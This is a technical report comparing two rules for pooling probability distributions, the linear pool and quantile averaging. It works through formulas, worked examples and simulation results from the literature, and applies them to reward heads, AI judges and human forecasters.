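# Averaging quantiles or mixing probabilities: how to pool uncertain judgments from reward heads, AI judges and forecasters

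## Two ways to combine several distributions into one

When several experts or models each give a probability distribution for the same unknown number, anyone acting on their judgments usually needs to combine them into a single distribution. Statisticians call this aggregation, or pooling, and have studied it mostly for panels of human experts and for forecasts of the economy, the weather and epidemics. AI developers face the same problem when several output layers of a reward model (reward heads) score a response, when several language models grade it as judges, or when people and models forecast the same quantity. In this report, a source is any person or software that supplies a distribution for pooling.

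The two simplest rules are the linear pool, which averages probabilities, and quantile averaging, which averages values. Suppose two sources grade the same answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and one puts all of its probability on 1 while the other puts all of its probability on 5. The linear pool gives 1 and 5 a probability of one half each. Quantile averaging puts all of the probability on 3, a score to which neither source gave any probability.

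Both results have a mean of 3, so a user who wants only one number can take either. The difference matters when a decision depends on the spread. For example, a developer might withhold any answer that has more than a 10% chance of scoring 2 or less. That chance is 50% under the linear pool and zero under quantile averaging.

### The two rules in formulas

A cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each value $x$ the probability $F(x)$ that the quantity is at or below $x$. The quantile function is its inverse: for a probability level $p$ between 0 and 1, it gives the value $Q(p)$ below which that share of the probability lies. If $F(110) = 0.84$, then $Q(0.84) = 110$. For sources numbered 1 to $k$, with weights $w_i$ that are not negative and sum to one, the linear pool is

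$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i F_i(x)$$

and quantile averaging is

$$Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i Q_i(p).$$

The weights in a linear pool must sum to one, or the pooled probabilities won't sum to one. Taylor and Meng (2023) point out in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that quantile averaging gives a valid distribution with any non-negative weights. Weights that sum to one are still the sensible choice. If two sources are both certain that the value is 5 and each has a weight of 0.6, quantile averaging gives 6.

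On a graph of the sources' CDFs, with values on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, the linear pool averages vertically. At each value, it averages the heights of the curves. Quantile averaging works horizontally, averaging the values at which the curves reach each height. In the 1-or-5 case, the first source's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 1, and the second source's curve does the same at 5. Between the jumps, the heights are 1 and 0, so the vertical average is a flat line at one half. At every height, the curves' positions are 1 and 5, so the horizontal average is a single jump at 3.

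Real sources are seldom certain. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, make the same comparison for two epidemic models whose predictions are normal distributions, one with a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The models give 84% and 2% chances of 110 cases or fewer, which the linear pool averages to 43%. Quantile averaging instead averages their medians, 100 and 120 cases, to get a median of 110. Doing the same at every quantile produces a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5, while the linear pool keeps two humps, one near each model's prediction. The central 80% of the probability runs from about 100 to 120 cases under quantile averaging, and from about 92 to 124 under the linear pool. Lichtendahl and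 colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that in general the two methods give the same mean and quantile averaging gives the smaller variance.

You can simulate the linear pool by picking one source at random, with probability equal to its weight, and drawing from that source's distribution. The linear pool is therefore a mixture, and its density is the weighted average of the sources' densities. You can simulate the quantile average by picking one probability level at random, looking up every source's value at that level, and averaging the values. For equal weights, Taylor and Meng's formula gives the resulting density as the harmonic mean of the sources' densities, each taken at that source's quantile for the same level. This is because the slope of a quantile function is one divided by the density, and averaging the functions averages their slopes.

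### Where the rules came from

Quantile averaging is also called Vincentization, after Stella Vincent, who studied how rats use their whiskers in a maze. If one rat learned the maze in twenty trials and another in forty, averaging trial by trial would mix the quick rat's practised runs with the slow rat's mistakes. In *The Function of the Vibrissae in the Behavior of the White Rat*, Vincent (1912) therefore divided each rat's record into the same number of consecutive groups, for example ten, and averaged the first groups together, then the second groups, and so on. Each average then covered the same portion of every rat's record, however many trials the rat had taken.

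Vincent averaged learning curves. In 1979, the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied the idea to distributions of reaction times and coined the word "Vincentizing". According to Sternberg (2023), in *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape*, the word has since referred to two procedures that can give different results. Ratcliff's own procedure sorts each person's reaction times into equally full bins and averages the bin means across people. The other procedure averages the quantiles themselves, and only this one is quantile averaging as defined by the formula above.

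Psychologists wanted a group curve to look like a typical person's curve. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives the example of five people whose error rates rise equally steeply with the difficulty of a problem, but from different starting points. The vertical average of the five curves rises more gently than any of them, while the horizontal average matches the middle person's curve. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) describes the same advantage for probability distributions. If the sources differ only in location and scale, the combined distribution keeps their common form. The benefit may be slight for small samples. Sternberg simulated samples of 30 to 200 reaction times and found that both procedures recovered the shape of the underlying distribution less well than two newer methods.

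*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the linear pool back at least to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. Stone considered a group that has to make one decision together. Its members agree on how good each outcome would be but disagree about the probabilities. Stone proposed taking a weighted average of their probability densities and choosing the decision with the highest expected value under that average.

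### What reward heads, judges and forecasters supply

The formulas need complete distributions, but AI sources often supply less. A reward head usually gives one number for each response, though some give a distribution, for instance as a mean and a standard deviation. An AI judge that grades on a scale from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each allowed score before it prints one, perhaps 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. A forecaster gives a probability when asked whether something will happen, and a list of quantiles when asked how much or when. Wang and colleagues mention the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% levels as a common list. A 90% prediction interval gives only two quantiles, normally the 5% and 95%.

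A single number counts as a distribution with all of its probability on one value, so two reward heads that return only scores are equivalent to the two certain sources. Quantile averaging then gives the ordinary average of the scores. The linear pool keeps each score as a possible value, with that head's weight as its probability. All the spread in the pool comes from differences between the scores, because each head's distribution has no spread.

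Which rule is more convenient depends on the form of the input. If judges give a probability for each score, the linear pool simply averages those probabilities score by score. If the inputs are quantiles at the same levels, quantile averaging simply averages the values at each level, while the linear pool first requires filling in each CDF between the listed points. Convenience is a weak reason to choose a rule, but it probably explains some choices in practice.

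### Why yes-or-no events leave no such choice

Quantile averaging is unsuitable for yes-or-no events because it needs ordered outcomes with meaningful values in between. For example, let 0 stand for "no" and 1 for "yes", and suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of "yes" and another gives 80%. The first forecaster's quantile function is 0 up to the level 0.7 and 1 above it, while the second's is 0 up to 0.2 and 1 above it. Their average is 0 up to 0.2, one half between 0.2 and 0.7, and 1 above 0.7. This means a 20% chance of "no", a 30% chance of "yes" and a 50% chance of something halfway between them, which cannot happen. The linear pool gives a 55% chance of "yes". With more forecasters, the probability that quantile averaging places between "no" and "yes" equals the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts.

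Taylor and Meng exclude such cases from the start. They note that where a CDF is flat, one height corresponds to a range of values, so horizontal averaging has no single value to use. The CDF of a yes-or-no forecast is flat between 0 and 1. Analysts can settle the ambiguity by always taking the smallest value in the range, as the calculation above does, but the average can still put probability on 0.5, which is not a possible outcome.

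Unordered categories cause a further problem for quantile averaging, because they have to be numbered arbitrarily. Suppose the question is which of three companies will release a product first. If one source is certain of company 1 and another of company 3, quantile averaging gives company 2, and a different numbering could give a different answer. The linear pool doesn't use the numbering. For events and unordered categories, the alternatives to the linear pool are therefore other ways of combining the probabilities themselves, such as the logarithmic pool, which takes their geometric mean.

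Scores from 1 to 5 fall between these cases and true measurements. They have an order, and a pooled value of 4.5 can reasonably represent an answer between the top two grades. But quantile averaging, unlike the linear pool, assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Any numeric question also contains yes-or-no questions about whether the value will fall at or below some threshold, and the two rules can give different probabilities for these. For example, someone could ask the two epidemic models only for the probability that cases will stay at or below 110. Averaging their answers gives 43%, the same as the linear pool of the full distributions, while quantile averaging gives 50%. A user who pools full distributions with quantile averaging and separate threshold questions with the linear pool will therefore have two different probabilities for the same event.

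### Checking a pooled distribution against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can compare the two rules on calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Over many questions, about 90% of outcomes should fall below the 90% quantiles. Overconfident distributions are too narrow, and underconfident ones are too wide. Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is, whatever the outcome. Howerton and colleagues repeat the usual advice to "maximize sharpness, subject to calibration", which means a narrower distribution is better only if it still captures outcomes as often as it should.

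A common check on calibration is the histogram of outcome ranks, or PIT (probability integral transform) histogram. For each past question, the analyst computes the outcome's rank $F(y)$, the share of the forecast's probability at or below the actual outcome $y$, and then plots how often each rank occurred. A flat histogram indicates calibration. A U shape means too many outcomes landed in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. If the ranks pile up on the right, the forecasts were too low. A forecaster who always repeats the historical distribution can also produce a flat histogram, so flatness does not prove that a forecaster knows much.

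Scores combine calibration and sharpness in one number. The quantile score, or pinball loss, judges a single quantile. If the forecast quantile at level $p$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$p\,(y - q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1 - p)\,(q - y) \ \text{ if } y < q.$$

Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, the score is 1.8 when the outcome is two units above the stated quantile and 0.2 when it is two units below, so a forecaster gets the lowest average score by stating the value that outcomes exceed one time in ten.

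The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, so it is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the outcome. The CRPS measures the distance between the forecast's CDF and this ideal one, in the units of the quantity, and again lower is better. It equals twice the average of the quantile score over all levels. For a single-number forecast, it is the absolute error. Both scores are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

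For the two sources that are certain of 1 and of 5, the linear pool's CDF is one half between 1 and 5, so its CRPS is 1 for any outcome in that range. Quantile averaging puts all its probability on 3, so its CRPS is the distance from 3 to the outcome. Quantile averaging does better if the outcome is between 2 and 4, with a perfect score of zero at 3. If the outcome is 1 or 5, so that one of the sources was right, quantile averaging scores 2 and the linear pool does better.

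## Computing both pools from parameters, quantiles, histograms or samples

The calculation for each pool depends on how the sources express their distributions. As a running example, suppose source A gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, source B gives one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the two have equal weights.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
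|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0 | 1 | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Source B | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 4 | 7.29 |
| Quantile averaging | 2 | 1.5 | −0.47 | 2 | 4.47 |
| Linear pool | 2 | 2.55 | −1.30 | 1.33 | 6.56 |

### Parameters

The quantile function of a normal distribution is $Q(p) = \mu + \sigma z(p)$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $z(p)$ is the quantile of the standard normal distribution, for example 1.645 at the 95% level. Averaging such functions gives

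$$Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \sum_i w_i \mu_i + \Big(\sum_i w_i \sigma_i\Big) z(p),$$

which is again the quantile function of a normal distribution. Its mean is the average of the means, and its standard deviation is the average of the standard deviations. For A and B, these are 2 and 1.5, so the 95% point is 2 + 1.5 × 1.645, or 4.47.

The same algebra works for any location-scale family, meaning a set of distributions that are all shifted and stretched copies of one shape, such as the logistic or Cauchy distributions. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) credits Thomas and Ross (1980) with proving that quantile averaging preserves only location-scale families. It credits Genest with proving that, among rules that compute each pooled quantile from the sources' quantiles at the same level, only quantile averaging preserves the shape of every such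 family. Fakoor and colleagues see both an advantage and a drawback in this. If the quantity really is normally distributed, the pool should be normal too. But if each source used a normal distribution only for convenience, quantile averaging still produces a normal pool.

Averaging the variances instead of the standard deviations is an easy mistake, and it would give A and B a pooled standard deviation of 1.58. A table of formulas in the paper by Howerton and colleagues averages the variances for location-scale families, but the paper's example, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, correctly gives 7.5 rather than the 7.9 that averaging the variances would give.

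Outside location-scale families, averaging the parameters generally only approximates quantile averaging. Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, pooled wind gust forecasts from neural networks that differed only in their random starting points. One type of network produced logistic distributions cut off at zero, since wind speeds can't be negative. These distributions don't form a location-scale family, but Schulz and Lerch averaged their parameters after finding that the difference from quantile averaging was negligible in their data. Another type of network produced the coefficients of a polynomial for the quantile function. Averaging those coefficients gives exactly the quantile average, because the quantile function is a sum of fixed curves weighted by the coefficients.

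The linear pool of A and B is not normal, and no average of their parameters describes it. Its CDF is

$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-4}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Finding a quantile takes a numerical search. For the 95% point, the CDF is 0.92 at $x = 6$ and 0.97 at $x = 7$, so the answer lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to 6.56. You can check this without a computer. Practically all of A's probability lies below 6.56 and contributes 0.5 to the CDF. B therefore has to contribute 0.45, which is 90% of its half share, and B's own 90% point is 4 + 2 × 1.28, or 6.56.

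Perhaps the most common error is to treat the average of the sources' 5% points as the 5% point of the linear pool. For A and B, that average is −0.47, but the linear pool gives a 17% chance of a value below −0.47. Averaging the 95% points gives 4.47. The interval from −0.47 to 4.47 is a 90% interval under quantile averaging, but it holds only 63% of the linear pool's probability. The average of the medians also differs from the linear pool's median (2 versus 1.33). In expert panels, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found larger prediction errors from averaging the experts' medians than from taking the median of their pooled distributions.

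### Lists of quantiles

Suppose A and B report only their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. A's are −1.64, −0.67, 0, 0.67 and 1.64, and B's are 0.71, 2.65, 4, 5.35 and 7.29. Averaging the two values at each level gives −0.47, 0.99, 2, 3.01 and 4.47. These values are exact, and the calculation needs no assumption about the rest of either distribution. *Learning to forecast*, a 2022 account of a forecasting project in a university course, gives this as the practical reason for pooling by quantiles, since the participants submitted quantiles at set levels and not full CDFs. If one source reports a 5% quantile and another a 10% quantile, the missing values have to be estimated before averaging.

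The linear pool requires more steps:

1. Draw a curve through each source's listed points to estimate its CDF between them.
2. Choose a shape for each tail, below the lowest listed quantile and above the highest.
3. Average the estimated CDFs at each value.
4. Search the averaged CDF for the quantiles that the user needs.

Taylor and Meng used a simple version of this for forecasts of Covid deaths, where each team submitted 23 quantiles from the 1% to the 99% level. They joined the points with straight lines. They placed the upper limit of each distribution as far above the last quantile as that quantile was above the one before it, and set the lower limit in the same way, but never below zero deaths. With the five quantiles from A and B (and no limit at zero), this method gives a linear pool with a 5% point of −1.40, a median of 1.33 and a 95% point of 6.80. The exact values are −1.30, 1.33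 and 6.56. The errors at the ends arise because the straight lines spread the probability between two listed points evenly, although the true densities fall towards the tails.

A smoother curve can reduce this error. *Package {distfromq}* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) describes an R package that fits a cubic spline, a chain of smoothly joined cubic curves, constrained so that the CDF never falls. By default, it adds normal tails.

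No curve through the listed quantiles can recover the tails because, as *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) points out, a list of quantiles carries no information about what lies beyond its outermost values. For example, the 99% point of the linear pool of A and B depends on B's distribution well above its last listed quantile. Three ways of filling in the tails agree with everything the sources reported but give different answers. Taylor and Meng's endpoints put the 99% point at 8.45. Normal tails fitted to each source's last two quantiles give 8.11, which is correct here only because both sources are normal. Cauchy tails, which fall off much more slowly, give 12.6 when fitted to the same quantiles.

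Analysts using long lists of quantiles have found the choice of tail less important. Taylor and Meng also tried ending each distribution at its 1% and 99% quantiles and got very similar results, although their main score covered only the levels from 1% to 99% and could not detect errors further out. The R package hubEnsembles, from the hubverse project for open-source forecast-combining tools, offers normal, lognormal and Cauchy tails. According to its guide, the choice usually has little effect except at the outer edges of the pooled distribution. Those edges matter to a user who cares about rare, very bad outcomes, so it is safer to ask the sources for more extreme quantiles than to rely on a default setting.

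Turning a list of averaged quantiles into a full distribution requires the same assumptions. Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, averaged the quantiles of several road temperature forecasts, joined the averages with straight lines and added exponential tails. They could then draw 1,000 simulated temperatures and calculate the share below freezing.

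Software can also switch between the two rules without an obvious warning. In hubEnsembles, the function `simple_ensemble` averages the numbers the sources supply, which gives a quantile average if they are quantiles and a linear pool if they are probabilities. Someone who runs it on a set of forecasts that includes both will therefore pool some questions by one rule and some by the other. A separate function, `linear_pool`, computes the linear pool from quantiles.

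### Crossing quantiles, gaps and repeated values

Quantiles cross when a lower level has a higher value than a higher level, for example a median of 4 with a 75% quantile of 0.67. No distribution has such quantiles. Averaged quantiles can't cross if each source's quantiles are in order and each source has one non-negative weight for all levels. They can cross if analysts let the weights vary by level, perhaps because one source is better in the tails and another in the middle. Giving B all the weight at the median and A all the weight at the 75% level produces the values above.

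Fakoor and colleagues discuss two repairs and prove that neither can worsen the quantile score summed over the listed levels, whatever the outcome. The first sorts the values, which gives a median of 0.67 and a 75% quantile of 4. The second finds the ordered list closest to the original in squared distance, which replaces both values with their average, 2.34. A repaired list can still be a poor forecast, so frequent crossing is a reason to recheck the weights.

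Flat stretches of a CDF can make quantiles ambiguous for measured quantities as well as for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a source expects a task to take either 1 to 2 weeks or 9 to 10 weeks, with equal chances and an even spread within each range. Its CDF is flat at one half from 2 to 9 weeks, so any value in that range is a valid median. One program may report 2 and another 5.5, which changes the average with another source's median. When the full quantile functions are averaged, this ambiguity affects only one level and leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. It matters more when the source reports only a few quantiles, including the median.

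Interpolation can also hide the gap. If the same source reports the smallest valid median, its 50% and 75% quantiles are 2 and 9.5 weeks. A straight line between them gives a 23% chance to durations between 2 and 9 weeks, which the source had ruled out. Building either pool from the interpolated curve carries this error into the result. More quantiles just above the 50% level would reveal the jump.

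If a forecaster's 5%, 10% and 25% quantiles for the number of cases are all zero, the forecaster is giving zero a probability of at least 25%, and the CDF jumps there. Ray and Gerding's software treats repeated values as a lump of probability at one point and fits a smooth curve to the rest. A program that assumes a continuous distribution may fail on such a list or spread the lump over nearby values.

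### Histograms

A histogram gives the probability of each of several ranges, or bins. When all the sources use the same bins, the linear pool averages the probabilities bin by bin. For example, suppose two sources forecast a delay using the bins 0 to 10 days and 10 to 20 days. One gives the bins probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The linear pool gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

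Quantile averaging requires the cumulative probabilities, which are 0.8 and 1 for one source and 0.4 and 1 for the other. The analyst merges these into one list of levels, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and finds each source's value at each level, assuming that probability is spread evenly within each bin. The values are 5 and 10 days at the 0.4 level, which average 7.5, and 10 and 16.7 days at the 0.8 level, which average 13.3. At 1, both are 20. The pooled histogram therefore has three bins: 0 to 7.5 days with a probability of 0.4, 7.5 to 13.3 days with 0.4, and 13.3 to 20 days with 0.2. Both pools have a mean of 9 days.

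Schulz and Lerch count these finer bins as an advantage of quantile averaging, because they smooth the forecast and make up for bins that were too coarse. The sources did not supply this extra detail, which depends on assuming that probability is spread evenly within each original bin. The linear pool also needs that assumption if the sources use different bins. The analyst cuts every histogram at every edge used by any source, divides each bin's probability among the pieces in proportion to their width, and then averages.

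When the bins are separate allowed values, such as whole-number scores, no probability needs spreading within a bin. The rest of the procedure is the same, except that each source's value stays constant between consecutive cumulative probabilities.

### Samples

Some sources can only produce random draws, which are enough to compute the linear pool because it is a mixture of the sources. If every source supplies the same number of draws and the weights are equal, the draws can simply be combined. The linear-pool function in hubEnsembles does this by default, according to its manual, *Package {hubEnsembles}*. If the numbers differ, combining the draws gives the sources the wrong weights without any warning. For example, if A supplies 10,000 draws and B supplies 1,000, A gets a weight of 91%. Weighting or resampling the draws corrects this.

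Quantile averaging has to match the draws by probability level. With samples of equal size, this means sorting each sample and averaging the smallest values, then the second smallest, and so on. If A's draws are 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2 and B's are 6, 3 and 4, sorting gives −1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 for A and 3, 4 and 6 for B. The averages are 1.0, 2.1 and 3.25.

Quantile averaging from samples requires sorting each set of draws first, so that the draws are matched by level. If an analyst averages independent draws in the order they arrive, a high draw from A will often be paired with a low draw from B, and the two will partly cancel. In the running example, this produces a normal distribution with the right mean of 2 but a standard deviation of 1.12, instead of the 1.5 that quantile averaging gives.

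Random sampling also adds noise, especially in the tails, where few draws fall. Quantiles at evenly spaced probability levels give the same accuracy with fewer points, so Schulz and Lerch used only 100 of them for quantile averaging but 1,000 random draws for the linear pool. When hubEnsembles builds a linear pool from quantile lists, it takes 10,000 evenly spaced quantiles from each source's estimated distribution.

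### Changing the measurement scale

The quantile average depends on the scale on which the sources express the quantity, but the linear pool does not. Suppose A and B forecast the base-10 logarithm of some quantity, and their medians of 0 and 4 correspond to 1 and 10,000 in ordinary units. Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale gives a median of 2, which corresponds to 100. Converting the forecasts to ordinary units before averaging gives a median of about 5,000. The linear pool's median is the same point on both scales, 1.33 on the logarithmic scale and 21.5 in ordinary units.

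Changing the scale doesn't affect the linear pool because it only relabels the values. "The logarithm is at most 2" and "the quantity is at most 100" describe the same event, to which each source gives one probability. Taking logarithms can change the result of quantile averaging, which averages the values themselves, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit affects neither pool if the weights sum to one, because it only shifts and stretches the scale.

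Scientists describe an earthquake's strength by its shaking amplitude or by its Richter magnitude, which is the logarithm of that amplitude. *Quantiles Equivariance* (2010) uses earthquake data to show that even a median depends on the scale when it is calculated as the average of the two middle values. Two of the listed earthquakes have magnitudes of 4.21 and 5.59. If one source were certain of the first value and another of the second, quantile averaging would give a magnitude of 4.90. Averaging the amplitudes instead would give the equivalent of magnitude 5.31.

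Both pools have the same mean on the scale used for averaging, but generally not after a nonlinear conversion. For example, an analyst who averages quantiles of logarithms and then converts the result to ordinary units will usually get a different mean from the linear pool's.

Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale is the same as taking their geometric mean in ordinary units. The hubverse guide shows how to do this, and its example, a forecast of weekly influenza hospitalizations in Massachusetts, gives a result close to the ordinary quantile average. The two averages differ more when sources disagree by orders of magnitude. If one expert's median for the probability that a dike will fail were one in a million and another's were one in a hundred, ordinary quantile averaging would give a median of about one in 200, which depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. Averaging on the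 logarithmic scale would give one in 10,000. A TU Delft course on expert judgment uses two experts' estimates of a dike's failure probability to show how far averaging quantiles and averaging distributions can diverge (*3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles*).

The linear pool can still depend somewhat on scale if it is built by interpolating between quantiles. B's 50% and 75% quantiles are 10,000 and about 223,000 in ordinary units. Linear interpolation between them gives a 62.5% quantile of about 117,000 in ordinary units, but about 47,000 on the logarithmic scale. The scale must therefore always be chosen before averaging quantiles, and also before building a linear pool when the sources supply only a few quantiles.

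## Deciding what disagreement between sources means

The two pools have the same mean, so the choice between them depends on whether disagreement between the sources should widen the pooled distribution. The linear pool counts disagreement as uncertainty about the quantity, whereas quantile averaging averages it out. Which treatment is closer to the truth depends on why the sources disagree and how well each source's stated spread matches its actual errors.

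### How disagreement enters each pool

Suppose source $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the weighted average of the means. A draw from the linear pool comes from source $i$ with probability $w_i$, and the expected square of a draw from that source is $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$. Subtracting the square of the pool's mean gives its variance:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2}_{W} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{D}.$$

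$W$ is the average within-source variance, and $D$ is the variance of the sources' means, which measures disagreement between sources. In the running example, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, $W$ is 2.5 and $D$ is 4, so the linear pool has a variance of 6.5.

A draw from the quantile average is $\sum_i w_i Q_i(U)$, where $U$ is one random probability level. Its variance is

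$$\text{Var}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}\big(Q_i(U), Q_j(U)\big) \le \Big(\sum_i w_i \sigma_i\Big)^2 \le W.$$

The first inequality holds because a covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, and the second because the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) proves for equal weights that the variance reaches $W$ only if the sources have the same shape and the same variance. A and B have the same shape but different variances, so their quantile average has a variance of 2.25, a little below 2.5. Differences in shape reduce the variance further. In Cooke's example, the quantile average of a uniform variable and its tenth power, both rescaled to a variance of 1, has a variance of only 0.83.

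The formula for the quantile average does not include $D$. If B's mean moves from 4 to 10, every averaged quantile rises by 3 and the standard deviation stays at 1.5, while the linear pool's standard deviation rises from 2.55 to 5.24. The width of a 90% interval under quantile averaging is the average width of the sources' 90% intervals, however far apart those intervals are.

Variance reflects only differences between the sources' means. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends the decomposition to the CRPS and related scores, under which two sources with the same mean but different spreads also disagree. Krüger proves that the linear pool's CRPS is lower than the sources' average CRPS by exactly the amount of this disagreement, whatever the outcome. If the outcome is 3, the sources that are certain of 1 and of 5 each have a CRPS of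 2, and the linear pool has a CRPS of 1. Disagreement therefore measures how much a user gains by mixing the sources instead of picking one at random. It does not show that mixing beats quantile averaging, which has a perfect score of zero in this example.

### Alternative possibilities or noisy copies

Howerton and colleagues link each rule to an assumption about the sources. The linear pool suits sources that describe alternative possibilities, any of which could be right. Quantile averaging suits sources that are noisy copies of one distribution, each with about the right spread but a centre that is too high or too low by chance.

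For example, two epidemic models may disagree because one assumes that immunity lasts and the other that it fades. Finding out which is right would favour one model, and nothing suggests that the truth lies halfway. But if the models have the same structure and their authors estimated the transmission rate from different small samples, a value in the middle is a better guess than either, and more data would have removed part of the disagreement.

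Howerton and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 people, none immune at the start, to see how much the premise matters. Four models with different average transmission rates predicted the total number of cases over 52 weeks and the number in the worst week. In one version, two models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed that it wanes after 26 weeks on average. The researchers then generated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible truths (five transmission rates, each with lasting or waning immunity) and scored both pools by CRPS.

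For total cases, the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging on 84% of the outcomes. If immunity lasts, nobody catches the disease twice, so the total can't exceed 1,000. If immunity wanes, the disease may die out after one wave or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases. Averaging quantiles across the two assumptions produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that is unlikely under either assumption.

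Waning immunity has little effect on the worst week, which comes during the first wave, so the models disagreed here mainly because their transmission rates differed. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of the outcomes. The figure rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, which matches the noisy-copies premise. Adding a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate moved the centres of both pools towards that model's forecast, but only the linear pool became much wider.

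The simulation generated all its outcomes from the same kind of model that made the predictions, with parameters inside the range the models covered. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. The simulation shows what follows if a premise holds, but not how often it holds. In another version, every model allowed for both lasting and waning immunity, and the two pools were similar. If the people who run the sources can include the main alternatives in their own distributions, the choice of pooling rule matters less.

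Two distributions can differ because they describe different quantities, not because their sources disagree. Cooke considers an expert who has described the sideways spread of an airborne pollutant at 10 km and 20 km downwind, when the user needs a distribution for 15 km. Suppose the expert's mean is 100 metres at 10 km, with a standard deviation of 20, and 180 metres at 20 km, with a standard deviation of 40. Mixing the two gives a standard deviation of 51 metres at 15 km, more than at either distance, although uncertainty should grow steadily as the plume travels. Quantile averaging gives a reasonable 30 metres. Cooke recommends it for this kind of interpolation but not for combining experts, because it was overconfident in more than half of 49 expert panels.

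### When nobody will observe the outcome

An analyst with enough past outcomes can compare the two rules directly. But many projections describe what would happen under a scenario, for example if a government took a certain measure or a new virus variant appeared. The scenario almost never happens exactly as specified, so analysts can rarely check the projection against what happened. In other cases, they have to make the decision before the data are available.

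Howerton and colleagues advise users to form a hypothesis about why the sources disagree, then use the linear pool if the disagreement reflects real uncertainty that the pooled distribution should keep, or quantile averaging if the disagreement resembles sampling error. This is hard to do because modellers don't always publish their assumptions and one set of predictions can contain several kinds of disagreement.

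A user who knows which sources share assumptions can apply both rules. With the four epidemic models, the user would average the quantiles of the two that assume lasting immunity, do the same for the two that assume waning immunity, and then mix the two results. Differences in transmission rate would largely cancel out within each pair, while the disagreement about immunity would remain in the final distribution. The mixture weights should reflect how plausible each assumption is, not how many models use it.

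Using a linear pool when the sources are noisy copies exaggerates the probability of extreme outcomes and may lead to more drastic measures than necessary. Using quantile averaging when they are real alternatives understates that probability and can leave decision makers unprepared. It therefore helps to work out the decision under both pools before arguing about which kind of sources they are. If a hospital would prepare the same number of beds either way, it doesn't need to resolve that argument.

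### Why mixing calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

One theorem seems to be a strong argument against the linear pool. Hora proved in 2004 that mixing two different calibrated density forecasts always gives an uncalibrated one. Gneiting and Ranjan extended this to any number of sources in *Combining predictive distributions* (2013) and showed that the mixture is too wide.

Their proof is short. For a calibrated source, the outcome's rank $Z_i = F_i(Y)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Because the linear pool averages CDFs, the outcome's rank in the pool is the average of its ranks in the sources:

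$$Z = \sum_i w_i Z_i, \qquad \text{Var}(Z) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j) \le \frac{1}{12}.$$

The variance can equal 1/12 only if all the sources always give the outcome the same rank. If they sometimes differ, a high rank in one partly offsets a lower rank in another, and the averages cluster around one half. Too few outcomes then fall in the pool's tails, which produces the hump-shaped histogram of an underconfident forecast.

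The preprint of the paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), illustrates the size of the effect. In a simulation, three calibrated sources each had information about a different part of what determined the outcome. Their typical standard deviations were between 1.73 and 1.79, while the linear pool's was 1.94. The variance of the pool's ranks was 0.066, compared with 0.083 (1/12) for a calibrated forecast. The same happened with eight forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, after a spread was fitted to each from its past errors. On new data, the variance of the ranks was between 0.067 and 0.074 for the separate forecasts, which were already slightly too wide, and 0.057 for the pool.

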